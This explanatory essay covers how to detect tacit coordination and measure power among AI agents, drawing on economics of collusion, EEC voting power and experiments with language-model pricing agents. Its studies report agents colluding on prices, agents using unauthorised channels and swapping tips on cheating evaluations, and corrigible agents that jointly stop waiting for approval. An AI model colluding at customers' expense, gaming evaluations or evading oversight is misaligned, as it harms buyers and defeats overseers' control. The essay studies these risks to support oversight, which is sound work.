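# Detecting tacit coordination and measuring power among AI systems

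## What tacit coordination and power mean, and why they are hard to measure

Tacit coordination is joint action without messages or an agreement, in which each participant adjusts to how it expects the others to react. Economists have long studied it in markets with few sellers, where prices can stay high even when the sellers don't communicate. Tacit coordination is now also a question for AI agents, which are programs that plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat with little human direction. Organisations already use them to answer customers, process documents and write code, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect one organisation's agents to deal more and more with those of another. Whoever oversees such a group will want to know whether its members are acting together and which of them has the power to change what the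 group does, but observing their behaviour is seldom enough to determine either.

### Two petrol stations

Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road both charge €1.80 a litre on Monday and €1.86 on Tuesday. The FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, explains in its guidance on price fixing that such a rise could come from an agreement, but it could also come from each station passing on a higher wholesale price.

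If the owners settled the new price over the phone, they engaged in explicit collusion, in which participants gain at the expense of others by communicating or agreeing. If they have never spoken, but each keeps its price up because it expects the other to respond to any cut with a cut of its own, their behaviour is tacit coordination. Because drivers pay the higher price, it is also tacit collusion, which is tacit coordination that benefits the participants at other people's expense. If each owner would have charged €1.86 whatever the other did, the matching prices are correlated behaviour, which means similar actions that come from a shared cause, with no mutual adjustment.

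The literature uses these terms inconsistently. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) use the economists' term "tacit collusion" but acknowledge in a footnote that it need not involve communication and that "tacit coordination" might be a better term for lawyers. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call it collusion whenever AI agents cooperate in an undesired way. This definition doesn't specify who must find the cooperation undesirable, and they list distinguishing useful cooperation from harmful collusion as an unsolved problem. Tacit coordination can be acceptable to the agents' owner, as when two warehouse robots learn to keep out of each other's aisles. Reid and colleagues use verbs such as "collude" and "negotiate" to describe patterns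 in agents' behavior without implying humanlike understanding or intent, which is a sensible way to read most work in this field.

### Three explanations for one price record

Suppose an investigator finds no calls and no messages, only two series of prices that move together. At least three explanations fit.

The stations' decisions may have a shared cause, such as the same pricing software with the same settings. Among AI agents, the counterpart is two copies of one model. Or the owners may decide separately, each by a different method, and respond to the same news. In the FTC's example, a drought cuts the wheat supply, and every affected farmer gets a higher price without any agreement among them. Or the owners may be adjusting to each other. Common software and common news also produce correlated behaviour, but only mutual adjustment can amount to tacit coordination.

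Manski (1993) named this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, using the example of a person moving in front of a mirror. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something outside causes both, however many times they watched the two move together.

According to the 1993 paper, a researcher who sees only how behaviour varies across a population must already know who belongs to which group to infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. For petrol stations, that means knowing which rivals each owner watches. Even then, the inference depends heavily on how far the things that define the groups overlap with the things that affect behaviour directly. Stations on the same road watch one another, but they may also buy from the same depot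 and serve the same commuters.

Owners who set prices separately and owners who adjust to each other can end up charging exactly the same prices. Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each pay *c* cents a litre for petrol. If the owners decide separately, each charges *c* + 20 and ignores the neighbour. If they adjust to each other, each charges the average of *c* + 20 and the neighbour's price. The only pair of prices that satisfies both owners' rules in the second case is again *c* + 20 each. Even if costs rose and fell for ten years, the two price histories would be identical once prices had settled after each change.

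Suppose only one station has to pay 4 cents more for delivery. If the owners ignore each other, that station's price rises by 4 cents and the neighbour's stays the same. If they adjust to each other, that station's price rises by about 2.7 cents and the neighbour's by about 1.3, even though the neighbour's costs haven't changed. An investigator can therefore learn more from one disturbance that affects a single agent than from years of prices rising and falling together.

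Evidence that a seller responds to a rival's price doesn't prove tacit coordination, because the seller may simply be competing. The FTC tells companies that they may match a competitor's offers as long as the decision isn't based on an agreement, and notes that such matching is common in highly competitive markets. To distinguish coordination from competition, an investigator needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the agents were not coordinating.

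Analysis of markets usually starts from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Ivaldi and colleagues begin with two firms that sell an identical good at the same unit cost. Suppose that cost is €1 and all buyers go to the cheaper seller. If both firms charge €1.50, either could take the whole market by charging €1.49, so €1.50 cannot be an equilibrium of a single round. Nor can any other shared price noticeably above €1. At €1, a firm would sell at a loss if it cut its price and sell nothing if it raised it, so neither gains by changing. Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is above the price in this one-shot equilibrium.

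The benchmark is harder to define outside the textbook case. When there are only a few firms, each one's best response to the others may already be a fairly high price, and Ivaldi and colleagues distinguish this "individual rivalry" from tacit collusion. A price above cost is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Repeated interaction can make mutual restraint self-enforcing, but an investigator can't infer collusion from that motive. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory can identify an industry's possible equilibria, including collusive ones, but offers little help in predicting which one its firms will reach. Investigators therefore have to examine how the firms actually behave and justify the benchmark they use for comparison.

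Distinguishing a shared cause from mutual adjustment is worthwhile because the remedies differ. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one instance of a model goes wrong in a given context, other instances are likely to go wrong too. To address this shared cause, Anderson wants the monitor to be a different model, ideally from a different family. To address mutual adjustment, regulators have sometimes changed what participants can see of one another. For example, Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission had container shipping carriers stop publishing their non-binding plans for future prices. Neither measure makes much sense for farmers who respond separately to the same drought.

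### Votes without power

Power raises a similar problem and has its own terms. A coalition is a subset of agents that acts, or could act, together. Felsenthal and Machover, in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*, dislike the word because in ordinary politics it suggests a standing alliance, whereas in the formal theory any set of voters counts. An agent or group is pivotal if the outcome would change without it. Coalitional power is what a group can bring about or block by acting together, and what each member adds to it. Structural power is influence over outcomes that comes from an agent's position in a network, market or workflow.

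Visible numbers such as votes, market share or tasks completed can be misleading measures of power. The standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1958. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number and so could never total 11.

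Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result. A proposal needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other five states cast exactly 11 in favour. They couldn't, because their weights were all even numbers. Belgium had only two votes, yet of the 32 ways the other five states could vote, Felsenthal and Machover count six in which Belgium decides the result.

A voting record would hide most of this. Felsenthal and Machover point out that a member with no influence still ends up on the successful side in half of all possible splits, by luck. In the 1958 Council, Luxembourg had no influence but would have been on the successful side in 32 of the 64 possible splits, compared with 38 for Belgium. An auditor who scored AI agents by how often the group's decision agreed with their advice would also mistake luck for influence.

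The example needs a qualification that textbooks often leave out. As *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains, the plain 12-vote rule applied when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. For other weighted votes, the treaty also required the approval of at least four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy then had enough votes but not enough countries, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth. So the same state, with the same single vote, had no power under one rule and some under another. (The practical stakes were small in any case. Felsenthal and Machover note that the treaty ruled out this kind of weighted voting until 1966, and that ministers rarely used it in the six years after that.)

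Alliances can also change an agent's power. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* supposes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg cast their five votes as a bloc, and that any two of them could decide its position. If Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg back a proposal, the whole bloc supports it and it gets 13 votes. If Luxembourg changes sides, the bloc does too, and eight votes remain. Luxembourg is now pivotal, and its score on a common power index (a number that summarises how often an agent is pivotal across possible coalitions) rises from zero to 0.10. This is coalitional power, and it depends on an assumption about the bloc that the paper defends with historical evidence, chiefly the three countries' economic union and their habit of taking common positions.

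However, joining forces can also reduce a group's power. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that, if everyone voted by tossing a coin under the 1973 weights, the three countries' separate chances of being decisive would add up to 0.2459. As a single voter, they would have a chance of 0.2031. Adding up individual scores therefore does not give the power of a group.

A state's position in negotiations can matter even without a bloc. Suppose that support for a proposal builds up through talks between pairs of states. France has won over Germany and Belgium, which makes ten votes. Belgium then persuades Luxembourg, which makes eleven, and Luxembourg persuades the Netherlands, which gives the proposal enough votes to pass. A measure based on links between players gives Luxembourg and the Netherlands half the credit each for that last step. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* applies such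 a measure and again finds a score of about 0.10 for Luxembourg. Part of this score comes from the method, since the paper links every state to every other, and in such a network even a member whose vote never counts gets a positive score unless one member can dictate the result. But there is some historical support for the idea. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the members talking, and in 1966 he proposed the compromise.

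Whether Luxembourg was powerless depends on the decision rule, whether the three neighbours voted as one, and whether conversations count. The paper quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who said of rival solutions of this kind that "they are indicators, not predictions."

### Power that nobody uses

An agent can hold power without using it. Under the plain 12-vote rule, Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands together have exactly the votes needed to pass a proposal. If Italy dislikes a proposal but knows that those four could pass it alone, it may settle for a small concession and vote yes, and Luxembourg may go along. The minutes then show all six states voting in favour. They don't show that Italy agreed because of a possible four-state coalition, since that coalition never formed.

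Markets work in much the same way. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, a collusive price holds because each firm expects that cutting its price would set off retaliation. If the threat works, no firm cuts its price or retaliates, so the price record contains no sign of what kept prices up. Where entry is easy, holding prices high would attract new firms, so a potential entrant that has never sold anything can help keep prices low.

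Measuring power held therefore means asking what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Felsenthal and Machover do this from the decision rule alone. They distinguish the resulting "a priori" power from actual power, which also depends on the voters' interests, persuasive skills and friendships. Some theorists have replied that such figures are useless for real institutions, whose members don't vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover defend them as a benchmark, because the gap between a priori and actual power would show how much those other factors matter if anyone could compute actual power reliably, which they call "a big if". The objection is stronger for AI agents in one respect, since copies of the same model are nothing like independent random voters. But the prospects for measurement are better in another, since an engineer can often rerun a workflow with one agent removed,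 which nobody could do with a country in a real voting body.

Coordination among AI agents became a practical concern in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work independently communicated through unauthorised channels during internal evaluations and coordinated their efforts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a wiki site to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. People could read those agents' messages afterwards, but agents that coordinate tacitly would leave none. Checking agents one at a time does not guarantee safety either. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to wait for human approval and accept being switched off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are each corrigible alone can together have a Nash equilibrium in which at least one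 of them does better by not waiting.

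## Four language models setting prices in one market

In a simulated market, unlike in a real one, a researcher can fix every seller's costs, prevent sellers from exchanging messages and run the same market again with different sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) did this with four language models, each the cheapest its provider offered: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee calls them Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

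Four firms each sold one product, and a language model set each firm's price. In every period, all four firms simultaneously chose a price between 0 and 5. Before choosing, each agent saw the prices all four had charged in the last 20 periods, its own sales and profit, and two short notes it had written to itself, a plan and an insight. Its instructions were to maximise the firm's cumulative profit over the long run. They didn't mention cooperation, undercutting or rivals' strategies, and they didn't explain how customers respond to prices. The agents could not send each other messages.

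Lee set up 11 kinds of market. In four, all the firms used the same model. In six, two firms used one model and two used another. In the last, each firm used a different model. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 periods and took the results from the last 50 periods of each run.

### Prices, profits and the collusion index

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used the same kind of market to study simpler learning programs, mostly in pairs. If firm *i* charges pᵢ, it sells

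qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [ Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

units per period, where the sum runs over all the firms. One way to read qᵢ is as the chance that a customer picks firm *i* rather than another firm or no purchase at all. In Lee's version a, the quality of each product, is 2, and a₀, the appeal of buying nothing, is 0. The number μ is 0.25 and describes how different the products seem to customers. With a smaller μ, a slightly lower price would attract more of them. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so a firm's profit is

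πᵢ = (pᵢ − 1) qᵢ.

In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, all four firms charge 1.33 and each earns about 0.08 per period. If they priced as a single monopolist would, they would charge 2.05 and each earn about 0.20. Almost a quarter of customers would then buy nothing, compared with fewer than 2% at the Nash price.

The collusion index, which Lee takes from Calvano and colleagues, places the firms' average profit π̄ between these two benchmarks:

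Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

πᴺ is the Nash profit (0.0815 before rounding) and πᴹ is the monopoly profit (0.2011). If the firms earn 0.17 each on average, the index is 0.0885/0.1196, or 0.74, so they have captured about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn above the Nash level.

### When holding back pays

Suppose all four firms charge 2.05 and one of them considers cutting its price to 1.50. Lee calculates that the cut would raise its profit in that period from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how the rivals respond. If they stay at 2.05, the firm can earn 0.34 in every period and has no reason not to cut. If they switch to the Nash price for good, it will earn 0.08 a period from then on.

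Let δ be the weight that the firm puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with a δ of 0.9 values a profit of 1 next period as much as 0.9 now. Holding the high price for ever is worth 0.20 + 0.20δ + 0.20δ² and so on, which adds up to 0.20/(1 − δ). Cutting once and then living with the Nash price is worth 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ),

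which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54.

By the same formulas, a cut to about 1.60 would earn 0.355, slightly more than Lee's cut to 1.50, and would raise the threshold to about 0.56. The threshold is lower with fewer sellers because each has a larger share of the cartel's profit. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.40 for their two-seller market.

An agent that follows Lee's instructions should give the next period a weight close to 1, because it has to maximise total profit over a game of unknown length. So the threat of a return to the Nash price would be more than enough to keep four such agents at 2.05. The calculation doesn't show that any of them makes or expects that threat.

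### What each model did

When all four firms used Claude, they usually agreed on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 periods and kept to it. Their average index was 0.79. Gemini firms averaged 0.72, with 16 of 20 runs near the monopoly profit. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled at higher prices, for an average of 0.24. The GPT firms never settled on a price, and their average index was −0.15.

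| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
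| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of its last 50 periods contain a price change of more than half a cent.

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. That fits these markets, which all used the same instructions, but the wording of instructions also affects prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pairs of sellers that both used GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, with two versions of a request to maximise long-run profit. The first version repeated that profit was the goal, and the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were above the Nash level with both versions, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close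 to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version already answered correctly when asked how pricing below the competitor affects sales volume, so the extra fact in the second version doesn't explain the difference.

### A low score at a high price

An index of −0.15 looks like fierce competition. In fact, the GPT markets had the highest average price of all 11 kinds, at 2.62. In 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that most customers bought nothing and the firms earned little. (In two other runs they slid below cost.)

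This problem arises because the index measures collusion by profit. When all firms charge the same price, profit rises as that price increases to 2.05 and falls as it increases further, so two very different prices can produce the same score. For example, the index is 0 if every firm charges 1.33 and, by Lee's formulas, also if every firm charges about 2.71.

The markets with two GPT and two DeepSeek firms show the problem. Their average index was −0.11, almost the same as in the pure GPT markets, but their average price was 1.55. Lee therefore also reports a price index, where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. The pure GPT markets score 1.78. Another check is consumer surplus, the value that customers get beyond what they pay, scaled so that it is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price. The pure GPT markets score −0.11, so customers fared worse than under a cartel,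 while the mixed markets score 0.91.

A price far above the monopoly level isn't evidence of successful tacit collusion either. The GPT agents' notes contained no profit calculations. They mostly described staying close to the other firms' prices and adjusting if the gap grew too large, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. The firms reacted to one another, but not in a way that benefited them.

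### What happens when models mix

Lee found no general tendency for markets with a mixture of models to collude less than single-model markets. Mixed markets averaged an index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many economists would expect a mixture to reduce collusion, because firms find it easier to settle on a common price when their rivals think as they do.

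Mixing models raised the index in some markets and lowered it in others, which the averages do not show. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms scored 0.73, well above 0.48, the midpoint between the scores of all-Gemini and all-DeepSeek markets. Markets combining Claude and DeepSeek scored 0.33, below their midpoint of 0.52. Markets with one firm per model scored only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the four single-model markets. The evidence for each of these differences is weak. After Lee corrected for making seven comparisons, only the markets with one firm per model still differed significantly, and only on one of the two tests.

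The most collusive mixture, Gemini and Claude, scored 0.92, higher than either model alone. But its average price was 2.08, lower than the 2.29 in the pure Gemini markets, and both firms and customers did better than with Gemini alone. Four of the pure Gemini runs had stuck at a price of 3.00, which hurt both groups. Part of the gain from adding Claude seems to come from avoiding that mistake.

Gemini differed from the other models from the first period. Every Gemini firm in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude firms barely changed theirs. When a market included Gemini, all its firms tended to settle at a higher price. Opening prices don't fully explain where prices settled. DeepSeek firms opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude, but markets with only DeepSeek firms had the lowest prices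 of the four because the firms kept undercutting each other.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern with models of different sizes. The larger model kept the price high and the smaller one followed, so a difference in size could strengthen collusion. Other differences between agents weakened it.

Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Gemini firms settled in 19 of 20 runs on their own, but in only 1 of 20 when they shared the market with two GPT firms. According to Lee, prices kept moving because GPT agents shifted slightly towards their rivals' prices each period, and the rivals treated each shift as new information and responded.

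In theory, one seller can also bring prices down by changing its strategy. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer, prices run from 0 to 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. They suppose that one seller earning no more than the median profit switches to a simple rule that does about as well over time as the best fixed price. They prove that if the sellers' original strategies formed a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, the average winning price then falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N with N sellers. This limit is 0.60 for four sellers and 0.06 for 100. But if the other sellers can adjust once they notice the switch, the price can stay high. GPT did not cause a comparable fall in Lee's experiment. It kept the price moving, but markets with two Gemini and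 two GPT firms still charged 2.06 on average, which is above the competitive level.

### Influence without profit

In the mixed markets, the firms that pushed up the price didn't earn the most from it. In the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one of each model, but Claude's average there was slightly higher than DeepSeek's (0.16 against 0.12).

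The markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek show how this happened. Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms 1.79. If firms charged exactly those prices, each DeepSeek firm would sell about 27% more than each Gemini firm under the demand formula, which would more than make up for its lower margin. The index, computed separately for each model, was 0.87 for DeepSeek and 0.59 for Gemini. Economists call this pattern price leadership. The leader keeps the price up and loses customers to followers that charge a little less. The gap lasted because Gemini firms rarely responded. After period 30, when a rival had just undercut a Gemini firm, the Gemini firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time.

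Leading may still have been worthwhile for Gemini. Gemini firms earned an index of 0.59 while DeepSeek undercut them, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek firms in their own markets, which had no leader.

Lee's design lets researchers measure a participant's influence directly by replacing the participant and seeing what changes. Switching two firms in a DeepSeek market to Gemini raises the average price from 1.51 to 1.82. Switching two firms in a Gemini market to GPT reduces the number of runs that settle from 19 to one. Each of these pairs is pivotal in its market. Their influence came from how the models behaved, not from structural power in the strict sense, because all four firms had the same costs and product quality, and Lee assigned models to positions at random.

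An auditor who ranked the agents by profit would therefore misjudge their power. DeepSeek would come first in its markets with Gemini, although its own markets show that it rarely reached such prices without help. GPT would come last everywhere, although it determined whether most of its markets settled. Lee concludes that a regulator who looks for the biggest winner will find a follower, because the firm that led prices up gained relatively little.

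### Testing for punishment

The threshold of 0.54 assumes that rivals punish a cut, and an investigator has to find out whether they do.

Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing a price cut. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices charged last period. After each period, it updates the entry for the price it just charged. It usually chooses the price with the best estimate, but early on it often picks one at random to learn more. With 15 possible prices, two sellers and a memory of one period, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and filling it in is slow. In a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. Two sellers then reached an average index of 0.85, and four reached 0.56.

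Once prices had settled, the researchers made one program cut its price for a single period and otherwise let both programs act as they had learned to. The rival cut its price too. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had cut its price earned less profit overall than it would have without the cut.

The researchers also ran cases in which punishment could not work. Programs without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and very short-sighted ones give too little weight to future profits to be deterred by a response. Both kinds set prices close to the competitive level, which is strong evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on the sellers' reactions to each other.

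Some researchers object that high prices can come from poor exploration. A seller that stops trying alternatives too soon may stick with a high price because it never learned that a lower one earns more. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, analyse sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and ignore their rivals' prices, so they cannot be punishing a rival. If these sellers experiment less over time, prices can settle almost anywhere. Three simulated runs of the same market ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and in between. If the sellers keep experimenting, prices reach the competitive level.

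Replying to other critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their tests with forced price cuts support this, at least for the programs they tested. But the result doesn't carry over to language models, which may not explore much.

Lee's four frozen Gemini markets look like poor exploration. All the firms charged 3.00, the price they had posted in the first period, and each earned about 0.034. According to the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.80 on its own would have earned about 0.54 in that period, 16 times as much. Computer scientists call such a shortfall regret, and some propose auditing sellers for it. Fear of a return to the Nash price can't explain why no firm cut its price, because each would have earned more at the Nash price than at 3.00. Yet the agents'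 notes described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave.

The evidence is less clear for the other markets. Gemini and Claude firms cut their prices after about half of fresh undercuts in the first 30 periods, and after about a fifth later on. Lee didn't force any cuts, so these figures describe only the undercuts that occurred, and late in a run those probably came mostly from markets that had never settled. They can't show what would have happened if someone had undercut a settled Claude market at 1.90.

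Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the missing test on other language models. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price (by 10%, for example), and compared the rival's response in the two versions. Because both versions used the same random draws, almost any difference came from the cut. They also needed a baseline for the response, since a seller maximising only this period's profit will partly match a rival's cut. In this market, such a seller lowers its price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for every 1 the rival cuts.

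Tran and Yu tested nine language-model set-ups without training them to set prices. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, punished a rival's price cut by matching it in full. It still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

Tran and Yu's experiments with trained agents show why an index can't settle the question. They trained one copy of a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept cheating, then had each trained agent play against itself. In the clearest runs, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, so an auditor with only the price records could not have told them apart. When Tran and Yu forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10%, the other agent in the first pair ignored the cut and the cheater gained, while in the second pair the other agent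 punished the cheater by matching the cut, and the cheater lost. Only four of the nine training runs against the cheating rival produced this punishment.

These results weaken one of the arguments in Fish and colleagues' study. In their data, a GPT-4 agent's price tended to follow its competitor's price from the previous period, which they interpreted as consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to optimize only for the current period, which gave it no reason to punish its competitor.

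Fish and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. The effect is small, and the researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, but a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Concern about price wars therefore seems to have helped keep prices up, whether or not a price war would have followed a price cut.

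What agents write is a less reliable sign of collusion. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help a seller collude. Several of the models that Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found that the model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the Nash level.

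### Prices matched to the penny

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing trial that compared agents with and without private messages. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude explicitly almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

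Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, and it may well be. But sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition, and Anthropic doesn't say how far the matched prices were above that level. It also doesn't report any forced cuts.

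Correlated behaviour is another possible explanation, because copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In a separate programming experiment, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents had given their working copy of the code the same name. A researcher could distinguish correlated behaviour from mutual adjustment by changing one seller's costs, or hiding the listings board from one seller, and seeing whether the others' prices moved.

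The trial shows that taking away private messages isn't enough to stop agents from pricing alike. A public price list gives each seller the information it needs to follow the others.

### How far Lee's results reach

Lee used the cheapest model from each provider and set reasoning to the lowest level available. Stronger models from the same companies may behave quite differently. When Fish and colleagues repeated their two-seller experiment with GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning, prices ended about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels. The aimless drift in GPT-5 nano's prices is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's other models would behave. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to go out of date.

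The customers were simulated by a formula, so they never learned, complained or remembered a firm that had overcharged them. No new firm could enter when prices were high. A real shop owner who charged three times cost and lost most of their customers would probably notice. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but the field evidence that Lee cites, such as the rise in margins at German petrol stations, concerns pricing software in general.

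The numbers in the instructions may also have shaped the results. Claude always opened at 2.50, exactly halfway between the lowest and highest prices allowed, and Gemini always opened at the round number 3.00. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, prices shifted position between the Nash and monopoly levels in six of the seven set-ups they tried with their own instructions, although a change of currency should make no difference. Lee tried only one currency scale and one price ceiling, and a different model might have been the leader with a ceiling of 10 instead of 5.

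## Pricing software at German petrol stations

In Lee's experiment, the researcher chose which model set each price, but real sellers seldom reveal what software they use. Researchers must therefore work out which sellers use pricing software before they can test whether it raises prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for petrol stations in Germany, where software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available in 2017. They measured each station's margin, which is the price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel. Among stations that adopted the software, margins rose only at those with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

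Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public database within a minute. Regulators introduced the rule to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets every station watch its rivals' prices almost continuously. The study uses this data for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

### Finding software that nobody disclosed

The researchers looked for stations whose pricing habits had changed abruptly. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked three habits week by week: how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted when a rival changed its price. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the final version drops the size of changes and adds two other habits, how strongly a station's prices respond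 to crude oil prices and how strongly they respond to local weather.

For each habit, a statistical test compares a station's behaviour before and after each week in a long window. The week with the largest difference, relative to the station's normal variation, is the most likely date of a break. A station counts as an adopter if at least two of its habits had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition. In the 2021 draft, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine on average, and those with a break in reaction time went from 64 minutes to 54.

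Some stations would meet the condition by chance. If each of the three habits in the draft had broken in a random week of the three years, about 15% of stations would have had two breaks within four weeks of each other. That is an upper estimate, because not every station had a clear break in all three habits, but it isn't far below the 21% that the draft classifies as adopters. The dates are better evidence of adoption, because more than half of the adopters' breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017, compared with about a sixth if the timing had been random. The trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, had reached German stations that summer. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, so the supplier is uncertain.

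### Why a simple comparison fails

Stations did not adopt the software at random. Even in 2016, future adopters were in more densely populated areas and faced more competition. An owner who buys new software may also be a better manager, or may be responding to a change in local trade. Without a correction for these differences, the researchers found that software made almost no difference to margins, so their main results depend heavily on the correction.

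Most German stations belong to a brand such as Aral or Shell, whose headquarters may train staff or pay part of the cost of new technology. A station is more likely to adopt pricing software if many of its brand's other stations have, for reasons that have little to do with its own manager or street. In the 2021 draft, a rise of 10 percentage points in the brand's share of adopters raises the station's own chance of adopting by about 6.5 points. The researchers used the brand's share as an instrument, which means they estimated the effect of the software using only the part of adoption that this share predicts.

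An instrument is valid only if it affects the outcome through adoption alone. A headquarters that promotes pricing software might also change its general pricing policy in the same months, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effect of that change. The researchers checked whether another brand's adoption rate also predicted higher margins, and it didn't. This makes a market-wide trend a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out a simultaneous change within one brand.

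In the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted, which includes the correction, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov, two of the paper's four authors.

### One adopter or two

Higher margins alone are not evidence of coordination, because software might also raise them by predicting demand better, for example by charging more when drivers are in a hurry. In that case, a station with no competitors should gain as well, and a station with one competitor should gain whether or not the competitor has software. If software raises margins by weakening competition, the gain may depend on whether the competitor has it too.

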